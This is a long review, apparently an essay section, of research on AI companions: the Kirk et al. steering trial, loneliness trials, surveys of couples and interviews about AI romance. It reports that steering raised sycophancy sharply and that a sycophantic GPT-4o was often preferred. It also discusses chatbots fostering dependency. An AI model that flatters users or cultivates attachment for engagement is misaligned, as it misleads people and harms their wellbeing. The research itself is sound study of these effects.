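If people respond to chatbots as gull chicks respond to a red rod, then strengthening a chatbot's social cues should strengthen the response, at least up to a point. The trial that Kirk and colleagues published in December 2025 comes closest to testing this. They made five versions of one chatbot, from cold to very friendly, and randomly assigned each participant to talk to one of them for a month. Following people for that long is unusual, because most research on AI companions measures them only once, according to RC Trust's *only time will tell* (2026), which announces a survey of the longer studies.

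### Setting the dose

The researchers varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, which is behaviour that suggests it has a personality, has feelings or wants a bond with the user. Examples are humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and self-disclosure that becomes more personal over time.

Kirk and her co-authors varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by using a steering vector, which acts on the model's internal calculations. A written instruction telling the model how friendly to be would have been the simplest method, but a user can undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently, and it is hard to write five instructions that are evenly spaced.

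As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A steering vector is another list of the same length. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, the researchers added a multiple of the vector to the activations:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. With made-up two-number lists, if h is (2.0, −1.0) and v is (0.4, 0.6), then λ = 0.5 gives (2.2, −0.7) and λ = −1 gives (1.6, −1.6). At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

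The researchers used a training method from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) to find a vector that changes only friendliness. The method compares a reply that shows the desired behaviour with one that shows the opposite, and adjusts the vector to widen the gap between their probabilities. The vector then makes the chatbot friendlier when its multiplier is positive and colder when it is negative.

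In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the chatbot was rose linearly with λ, as intended, and its replies stayed coherent. The researchers also simulated users who demanded a different style partway through, such as asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. The steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 on a 10-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions changed by about 4 points.

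However, the vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. People who got a warmer chatbot probably also got a more agreeable one, and we can't tell from the trial which of the two they responded to. The red rod also combined several features, which Ross-Smith separated by adding and removing them one at a time.

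### The two trials

The main trial ran between April and June 2025 and enrolled the 2,028 UK adults from the intake survey, who were chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each participant talked to one version of the chatbot, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 400 people used each version, and 1,820 people in total were still taking part in the final session.

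Kirk and colleagues also randomised the conversation topic and the chatbot's memory. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy with the chatbot, which argued for each proposal. Half had a chatbot with a memory of past conversations, and half had one that started afresh each day.

In a second trial, the researchers gave 1,506 other people a single session and contacted them again a month later. Comparing the two trials shows which effects need repeated exposure, but this comparison is weaker than those within either trial because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

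### What people liked and what they missed

The main analysis compares the two friendly versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0). All measures in this table run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Likeability | +5.4 | Advantage shrank |
| Helpfulness | +0.2, not a reliable difference | Little change |
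| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with friendlier versions |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with friendlier versions |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Little change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The friendly versions made a much better first impression, but most of their advantage in engagingness had gone by the twentieth session. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. Gull chicks also lost interest in the most attractive model when they saw it too often, but that experiment showed nothing like the cold versions' growing appeal.

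Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with friendlier versions. Meanwhile, people felt less and less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it. Excitement usually fades in human relationships too, but the researchers point out that mutual understanding should then deepen.

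Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, which makes it harder to interpret. In earlier weeks, "finished this week" meant a weekend without the chatbot, but on the last Friday it meant losing the chatbot for good. That permanent loss could have made people sadder even if they had not grown more attached.

The topic of conversation affected some kinds of attachment, including reliance, more than the chatbot's friendliness did. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its advice or information. Friendly versions raised reliance by 2.7 points, and emotional topics raised it by 8.6. The effect of emotional topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, even though people came to find those conversations less helpful. People may therefore come to rely more on a fairly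 cold chatbot if they discuss a divorce with it than on a warm one if they only discuss rail fares.

Giving the chatbot a memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't, but memory didn't change how much they liked the chatbot or affect most other outcomes. One reason may be that the friendly versions seemed to know people even without a memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points higher for remembering them than the others did.

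### Saying goodbye

People don't always report their feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues used the optional goodbye at the end of the study as a test of behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

After a month, 44% of participants said goodbye to the chatbot. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left without saying goodbye. Politeness probably accounts for some of the goodbyes, since many people say please and thank you to machines. But the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after the single session in the second trial, which implies that about 28% said goodbye in that trial. Something beyond politeness seems to have developed over the month.

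Goodbyes were most common with a moderately friendly chatbot. They were also fairly common with the coldest one, so the friendly and cold versions did not differ reliably on average. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for every other version. This suggests that goodbyes do not measure only how strongly friendly cues work.

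### Liking, wanting and the demand for more

The researchers interpreted these results using a distinction between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together but can occur separately. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the theory that made the distinction well known. According to this theory, certain dopamine systems in the brain produce wanting but not pleasure, and drugs can make these systems lastingly oversensitive in some people, who then want the drug more without liking it more.

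Kirk and colleagues used engagingness and likeability to measure liking, and separation distress to measure wanting. They then sorted participants by whether each had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of developing dependency. Friendly versions made this pattern more likely. About 25% of people given a friendly version showed it, compared with about 21% of those given a cold one, or one more person for every 23 given a friendly version instead. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version (roughly 27%) and people who debated policy with a cold one (roughly 18%). The first combination is the closest to how people use AI companions.

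"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Sadness that something has ended isn't the same as a drive to get it back. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that wanting, in this theory, need not be conscious, so a questionnaire could miss it. The trial also fixed how often people used the chatbot. Letting participants use it whenever they liked could have shown whether some returned more often while enjoying it less, which would be much better evidence of wanting.

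Intending to seek AI companionship in future is closer to wanting in the ordinary sense. A month with a friendly version raised this intention by 5.8 points, and a month of emotional conversations raised it by 7.5. A single session had no reliable effect a month later. The researchers worry that demand could become self-reinforcing, with people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot coming to want more AI companionship, companies supplying it, and further use raising demand again.

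The trial supports only the first step, and only for intentions, because nobody checked whether participants went on to use a companion app. Friendliness was randomised, so its effect on intentions can't be explained just by people who like companions ending up with friendlier chatbots. The participants who were saddest to lose the chatbot also had the strongest intentions to seek another, but that is a correlation and could reflect a general enthusiasm for AI.

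### A better mood but no better health

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score.

The friendly and cold versions had almost identical effects on emotional and social health, differing by 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations respectively. The margins of error exclude a benefit larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that a month of short conversations with a friendly chatbot is no better for people's emotional or social health than a month with a cold one. The comparison doesn't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

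In the second trial, people who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had only one session. Those who debated policy did slightly better than the single-session group. Kirk and colleagues found no direct harm from emotional conversations, but suggest that these conversations may take up time people could have spent on something more useful.

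People felt better right after talking to a friendly version, by 2.5 points more than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. These small lifts in mood added up to nothing measurable, which fits the idea of a cue without the benefit that normally comes with it. In the stricter sense of a supernormal stimulus, people must also lose something by responding to it, and ten minutes a day leaves little time for a chatbot to displace friends or sleep.

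### Why the middle dose won

The most important result for the supernormal-stimulus claim is that engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and intentions to seek companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. This rules out the simple account that a stronger social cue always draws a stronger response. It also counts against the kind of open-ended preference that Staddon's argument allows, at least within the range tested. It is compatible with peak shift, in which the response rises slightly beyond the familiar cue and then falls.

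But the trial can't show whether the response peaked beyond the natural cue, because nobody has worked out where a human friend would fall on the scale of λ. If an attentive friend would score about 0.2, people responded most to a chatbot that sought a relationship more strongly than a friend would, as the supernormal-stimulus claim predicts. If the friend would score 0.5, the chatbot people preferred only matched a friend, and if 0.8, it sought a relationship less strongly than a friend would. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the researchers tested nothing between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

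It would be easy to estimate roughly which λ matches the way human friends talk. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4.1, to score chatbot replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Someone could have it score messages between human friends in the same way, then find the λ at which the chatbot's replies get similar scores. The match would be imperfect because, unlike a friend, a chatbot that mentions a childhood holiday never had one.

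That difference may explain the fall at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the fall to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. On this explanation, people expect a machine to be friendly but are put off when it claims a past or gushes with emotion. However, belief that AI really is conscious kept rising with λ, even at the highest dose, which complicates this account. People apparently didn't dismiss the friendliest version as an obvious fake, though they could have found it unsettling because it seemed more alive.

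Alternatively, the average may combine two groups that respond differently. Before the trials, 56% of participants were fairly enthusiastic about humanlike AI and 44% were sceptical. If going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1 raised the enthusiasts' ratings by 4 points and lowered the sceptics' by 10 (made-up numbers), the average would change by 0.56 × 4 − 0.44 × 10, or about −2.2 points. The curve would turn down even though most people's liking was still rising. Separate curves for the two groups would be more informative about companion app users than the average is, since people who download these apps are presumably mostly enthusiasts.

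Incoherence is a less likely explanation because, in the preliminary study, replies stayed clear across this range and the model's scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2% to 5% of normal.

The curve also has little bearing on romance, because the chatbot had no romantic persona, avatar or sexual content. The trial therefore tests the attachment claim but barely tests the mating claim. It also couldn't test constant availability, perhaps the most exaggerated feature of AI companions, because everyone had the same short daily session.

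### Where commercial chatbots stand

Kirk and colleagues also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on the 10-point scale. The median model released in 2025 matched the steered chatbot at λ = 0.28.

Ordinary assistants are therefore more than halfway from an unsteered Llama to the dose at which people in the trial found the chatbot most engaging and became most attached to it. Each unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points on the same scale, so at 0.95 points a year the median model would reach that dose in roughly six months.

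That projection is uncertain because the scoring used single replies, and a chatbot may become more or less personal over a long conversation. Companies can also make their chatbots less personal, as ChatGPT users felt OpenAI had done with GPT-5. If companies aim for whatever people find most engaging, the trial suggests they would stop near λ = 0.5, since the friendliest version was less popular.

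### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later test is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In the longest of its five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

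The two trials found opposite trends in how well people felt the chatbot understood them. This feeling grew over the three weeks in the sycophantic and neutral groups, and faster in the sycophantic group, but it fell in the British trial. The difference could come from the model or from the questions, since Kirk and colleagues asked weekly and combined feeling understood with feeling connected. The kind of cue may also matter. Agreement with someone's view of a quarrel might keep its effect longer than jokes and simulated emotion, but testing this would require varying the two separately.

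Ibrahim and colleagues also asked how well participants felt understood by the people in their lives, which provides the human benchmark that the British trial lacks. People scored 0.56 points higher than the chatbot in the neutral group, but only 0.13 points higher in the sycophantic group. The stronger cue brought the chatbot almost level with people but not above them, so on this measure it was a very good imitation rather than a supernormal stimulus. The comparison is uneven, because participants had known most of those people for far longer than three weeks.

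In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three versions for three turns each, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. This preference may not last, since the friendly chatbot's advantage in the British results was greatest at the start.

Kleinert (2026) reports in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one after emotionally engaging conversations, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself. Self-disclosure is one of the behaviours the steering vector increased, so here an exaggerated cue did draw a stronger response than the natural one.

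But this happened only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. When participants believed they were talking to an AI, they wrote shorter replies and felt less close, although some closeness still developed. People who use AI companions know they are talking to software, so their situation differs from the condition that favoured the AI.

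## Effects on loneliness, wellbeing and human relationships

An AI companion meets the stricter definition of a supernormal stimulus only if its users lose something that human bonds provide, such as lasting relief from loneliness, practical help or, for couples, children. This could happen if the companion makes them feel better only briefly, or if it takes up time they would have spent with friends and partners.

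### Relief that lasts for one session

Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and his colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. De Freitas thinks the main reason is that users feel heard.

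In a week-long study, participants' loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session with a chatbot and fell by about 7.6 points afterwards, or roughly a fifth. They had predicted a drop of only 4.4 points, so they were probably not just reporting what they expected to feel.

The relief shrank by about 0.4 points a day, and it did not accumulate from one session to the next. Loneliness declined gradually over the week, but it also declined in a control group that did not talk to the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may have found the study's daily check-ins caring. Because taking part in a study can make people feel less lonely, trials without a control group may overstate a chatbot's effect.

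### Three longer trials

Three randomised trials followed people for two to four weeks. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and their colleagues compared a chatbot with a human, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, compared several ways of using ChatGPT.

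| Trial | Participants | Duration | Groups | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reported by UBC News | 296 first-semester students | Two weeks, daily | Chatbot friend, human peer, or one-sentence journal | Fell only with the human peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, of whom 155 finished | Three weeks, 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
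| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Four weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or one of two voice styles, with one of three types of topic | Fell slightly overall (coefficient −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4) |

### A chatbot against a stranger

Li and her colleagues built a chatbot called Sam to act like an ideal supportive friend by listening to students, validating their feelings and checking in on them. Other students texted a randomly chosen first-year student instead. Everyone used the messaging app Discord and completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

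Students who talked to Sam reported less negative feeling afterwards than those who wrote in a journal. But after two weeks, talking to Sam had reduced loneliness no more than journaling had, while texting another student had reduced it. UBC News does not report by how much.

The result is evidence against the supernormal-stimulus claim because the trial came close to comparing an exaggerated cue with the natural one. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students benefited more from the humans. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to continue the routine after the study ended.

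Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it. The students were more likely to return a person's empathy than Sam's. This is in some tension with De Freitas's idea that chatbots can engage the caregiving system, but Sam's role was to give support, not to ask for it. Researchers could test Li's explanation by giving some students a version of Sam that describes troubles of its own. If she is right, that version should relieve loneliness more, unless people feel they matter only when the other party really needs them.

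De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student could also introduce someone to other people. These are fair objections to treating the trial as a test of conversation alone, but the chance to meet more people is also a benefit of human bonds.

New students are an unusual group too. They are at risk of loneliness but have potential friends all around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

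### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano's control group played Wordle, Connections and a mini crossword, so the researchers could separate the effect of a companion from that of a pleasant daily task on a phone. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships.

Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had used the chatbot, and they averaged 6.6 days a week. But a trial with fewer than 80 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm. The larger British trial also found that a friendlier chatbot did no more for health than a colder one.

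After one and two weeks, however, the Replika group wanted company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game group did. The scores after the first week were 1.95 and 1.46 on a five-point scale. The gap had disappeared by day 21. If Replika had been satisfying people's need for company, it should have lowered this desire. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the result as a wish to connect with other people, but the questions did not specify people, so participants could have counted a chatbot as company.

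The trial also gives a reason to distrust users' own accounts. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their scores on the social health questionnaire. Perhaps the questionnaire did not capture real improvements, or perhaps people who enjoyed the chatbot credited it with changes it had not made.

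Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 respondents in the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. If Replika were an irresistible cue, people should have been at least as likely to keep using it as to keep playing Wordle. However, the researchers had assigned people to Replika, and those who seek it out presumably find it more compelling.

A wellness chatbot, which is a different kind of chatbot, has done better. In a six-week trial that De Freitas cites and helped to run, students given the chatbot became less lonely than students given nothing. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot, because any regular activity that students believe is good for them might also help.

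### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over four weeks and socialised slightly less with people. Neither change is good evidence of a chatbot effect, because every group used a chatbot. The researchers say that holidays or the season could explain both changes, and De Freitas makes the same criticism.

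The best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialising less, and they reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use. The coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence, on scales of four to six points. Guingrich and Graziano describe these effects as small.

Participants chose how long to talk, so the comparison between heavy and light users was not randomised. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't account for changes during the study. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer, even if ChatGPT didn't cause the loneliness.

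Two versions of the findings also conflict. In the March 2025 text, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier. An apparently later abstract, for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions and keeps only the finding about heavier use.

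The later conclusion is safer because the earlier analysis adjusted for daily use, which the voices themselves increased, from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. This may explain why the two analyses differ. If only very lonely people typed to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day, but the voice led all sorts of people to talk for that long, then among ten-minute users the voice group would look less lonely even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

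### A year of surveys

Four weeks may be too short for people to drift away from their friends. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

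When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more four months later. More chatbot use also predicted more isolation four months later. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore each increase the other, but the study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection.

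Folk and Dunn emphasize different parts of the result. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions and cautioned against calling them a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be responsible. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the possible effect of chatbot use on loneliness the more surprising and important half of the result. In their paper, they describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is clearly stronger, because that pattern appeared on both measures.

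### How selection distorts comparisons

If lonely people seek out chatbots, users can be lonelier than non-users even if the chatbots help them. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them start using a companion app along with a tenth of the others, then 100 of the 180 users are lonely at the outset, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
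| Number of people | 180 | 820 |
| Lonely, if the app has no effect | 100 (56%) | 100 (12%) |
| Lonely, if the app cures a fifth of its lonely users | 80 (44%) | 100 (12%) |

In the last row, the app has helped 20 people and harmed nobody, but its users are still almost four times as likely to be lonely as everybody else. A researcher who surveyed these people only once could easily mistake the app for a cause of loneliness.

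A widely reported Stanford study analysed conversations from over 1,000 users of Character.AI, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Their wellbeing might well have been low before they downloaded the app. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* makes the same point about a correlation of −0.47 between wellbeing and using chatbots mainly for companionship. The correlation is fairly strong, but it could arise whether the chatbots relieve loneliness or worsen it.

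Randomised trials avoid this problem but mostly recruit people who never chose an AI companion. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Researchers could recruit established users and ask a randomly chosen half to stop for two months. The first weeks would be hard to interpret because a pause might cause grief, as happens when a company changes users' companions. By the end, though, it should be clearer whether those who stopped were seeing more of their friends or were just lonelier.

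### Young couples

The clearest way to look for signs that AI companions replace human partners is to study people who already have a partner they could neglect. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby and colleagues compared partnered young Americans who both chatted and role-played often with a romantic AI companion, about 9% of the sample, with everyone else. They estimated how likely each group was to report a high-quality relationship, adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

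| Aspect of the human relationship | Regular users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| High satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| High stability | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| Good communication | 73.9% | 82.4% |

Regular users had 46% lower odds of being in a stable relationship, which the report describes as a drop in likelihood. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, and the probability was about a third lower. This is still a large difference, but people in shaky relationships may be turning to AI because of that instability. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which came first, although a heading in their summary says AI companions "decrease the stability" of relationships. The two institutes that published the report exist to promote marriage and family life, and the report calls romance with AI "counterfeit".

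The higher satisfaction scores came entirely from questions about physical intimacy. Regular users also reported slightly more sex with their human partners, whereas sexual substitution would reduce it. They reported more pornography use and masturbation too, so they may simply have a stronger interest in sex.

Among AI companion users, 68% said they used them believing that this enhanced their human relationship, and 54% said they used AI to replace specific human relationships, so at least 22% said both. For instance, a user might confide in an AI instead of a friend and feel calmer with a spouse as a result.

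Among frequent users, 60% wished their partner behaved more like the AI and 68% wished their conversations were more like those with the AI. The report's summary gives lower figures of 50% and 56%. Even the lower figures suggest that many users prefer some of the AI's qualities to their partner's, but they don't show that users would rather have the AI than their partner.

Differences between men and women are relevant to the mating claim. Among frequent users, about 62% of men and 40% of women wished their partner looked more like their AI companion. The gap between the sexes was only about half as wide for behaviour and for conversation. This gives some support to sexual strategies theory, though men and women may have been using quite different avatars.

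Some of the harm may fall on the human partner. Three in ten regular users said their partner knew nothing about the AI companion. Of the frequent users who were hiding something, 69% said it was important that their partner did not learn the full extent of it.

### How AI romances begin and end

One-time surveys can't show how a relationship with an AI develops. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who were 18 to 25 when they began a romance with an AI. Twelve of them also annotated screenshots of important moments in their chats. Six of the relationships had ended by the time of the study.

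Most of the relationships began during difficult times, with participants describing loneliness at university, family quarrels, rejection and exam stress. Others wanted to explore a fantasy, or had seen a chatbot on TikTok or YouTube. The relationships deepened because the AI was always available and participants could tell it their troubles without feeling like a burden. It became part of their routines, and some imagined a shared future with it. One woman told her companion that she was pregnant, and they role-played prenatal check-ups and shopping for baby clothes.

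Thirteen of the 16 participants had conflicts with their companions and seven broke up with them, often because the AI lost its memory or changed after an update. Some gradually stopped using their companions when their exams finished or their social lives improved. Others came to find the AI inadequate. One participant, angry with her companion, told it she was going to bed and became more upset when it simply wished her goodnight.

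Five of the seven people who broke up with their AI companions later went back. One said being without her companion "feels like taking drugs", apparently meaning withdrawal. Another returned after about a year because he was lonely. He thought he would need AI companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life, which suggests that he used them more because he lacked company than because he preferred them to people.

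Most participants thought the relationship had done them good overall. One woman used her Replika as "a trial run" before college. During the romance, she stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her evenings texting the AI. But its encouragement made her more confident, and she then made many friends she might otherwise have been too awkward to approach. A study of her social life could have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether it was done in July or October.

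Others described longer-lasting losses. One woman felt she had become worse at comforting people after so much one-sided validation. Another said talking to her AI made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A man compared everyone he met with his "perfect" AI and noticed their faults more quickly. Four of the 16 wondered whether, or believed that, they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death.

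Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities devoted to AI companions, so people who had tried an AI romance and lost interest were unlikely to take part. The interviews are good evidence that these experiences occur, but they can't show how common they are. Participants were also explaining their own lives in retrospect, and the woman who made friends at college might have made them anyway.

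### Signs of addiction

Several of those interviewed used the language of addiction. To look for signs of it on a larger scale, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions. The model sorted the companions into ten roles, such as friend, romantic partner and coach. It then looked for signs based on six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

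- The activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour.
- They use it to change their mood.
- They need more of it over time, which the researchers adapted to mean growing attachment to the chatbot.
- They feel distress when they can't do it.
- It disrupts their work, relationships or goals.
- They try to stop and fail.

Mood change was the most common sign for every role, appearing in 38% of interactions with AI romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with romantic partners. This is surprising if romance is the most powerful cue, but it may reflect what people choose to post. Someone with an AI coach is likely to write about work and goals, where disruption is easy to notice.

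The researchers stress that they inferred these signs from posts and did not diagnose anyone. In one example, a user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. The model labeled this as two signs of addiction, mood change and preoccupation, but many people in the first weeks of a human romance would also meet that low bar. Repeated failure to stop, or serious damage to work and relationships, would be much better evidence of addiction.

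The sample also favours dramatic stories. The researchers kept posts from the Character.AI community only if their upvotes exceeded their downvotes by more than 25. The model's labels for signs of addiction matched human judgements 80% of the time, so small differences between roles mean little.

The Reddit data and the Replika trial are compatible if most people can easily stop using an AI companion but a minority can't. The minority would post about it, while the majority would uninstall the app. We can't tell from either study how large the minority is.

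### Users who say an app saved their lives

The most serious benefit users report is help with suicidal thoughts. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thinking. They volunteered this in answers to open questions, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. These 30 were more likely to be depressed than the other students.

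Survivor bias makes it hard to interpret the figure of 30 users who felt the app had saved them. A survey of current users can't include anyone who died. Chen and Hiniker mention one such case, an American teenager who killed himself in 2024, believing that death would let him be with his AI companion. The survey is also likely to miss people who left because the app made them feel worse.

The study also had no comparison group. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and some of the 30 might have turned to a friend or a helpline if they had not had Replika. Their accounts still shouldn't be dismissed. If the app ended suicidal thoughts for even a few of them, that is a much larger benefit than any average change in loneliness, and a trial with 80 people per group would almost certainly fail to detect it.

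AI companions can also support professional treatment or undermine it. In Chen and Hiniker's study, an autistic man who saw his therapist twice a week used his companion to calm down between sessions, usually in about 20 minutes. One woman became better at taking her medication. Another participant stopped both his medication and his therapy because he felt his AI had helped enough. He reported less anxiety, but he had no clinician to notice if it returned.

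### Who gains and who loses

People who need comfort when nobody is available probably gain the most from AI companions, since short-term relief is the best-supported benefit. People who lack social confidence may gain from practice, provided they go on to use it with other people. Heavy users with few other relationships seem to be most at risk, though the evidence is mostly correlational.

In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, Gill reviews research on boys and young men and concludes that the benefits and risks of AI companions are both concentrated among the isolated, the neurodivergent and the distressed. He cites a British survey in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person, compared with 12% of other children. He calls the evidence weak and the potential benefits significant, and warns that banning minors from using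 AI companions could deprive some of them of the only listener they regularly use.

Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of their 78 Replika users as vulnerable, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. These users reported no greater effect on their relationships than the others did. Vulnerability alone may therefore not predict who comes to harm, but the groups were small, and three weeks of paid use differs from years of dependence.

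The effect of an AI companion probably also depends on what it replaces. An hour with the chatbot does little harm if it replaces an hour of television, and much more if it replaces dinner with a friend. Someone with no friends nearby has less to lose on any one evening, but may lose more over a year if relief from loneliness removes the motive to meet people. Trials could measure this by asking participants to keep a diary of how they spend their time before and after they start using the chatbot.

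### Dating, partnership and births

The mating claim implies that people who pursue romance with chatbots will form fewer human couples and have fewer children. The evidence on partnership is limited and mixed. Chen and Hiniker's participants included a man who thought his AI had made him a better future boyfriend, and others who had lost interest in human romance.

By raising expectations, AI companions could also either help or hinder human relationships. One participant's human ex-boyfriend had never listened to her, but her AI did, and she then wanted a human partner who would too. The AI will have helped her choose better if she finds one, though she may stay single if nobody can match it. Another woman considered her AI so ideal that she could accept a marriage arranged by her family, even without love. Her AI romance might lower her hopes for marriage without making her less likely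 to marry or have children.

Hedrih reports that Folk and Dunn asked their participants about breakups, new steady relationships and becoming a parent, to account for other influences on loneliness. A breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so people did not generally seem to replace a lost partner with a chatbot. Researchers could use the same kind of data to test whether single people who use chatbots socially are slower to find a partner, as long as they also recorded how much each person wanted one.

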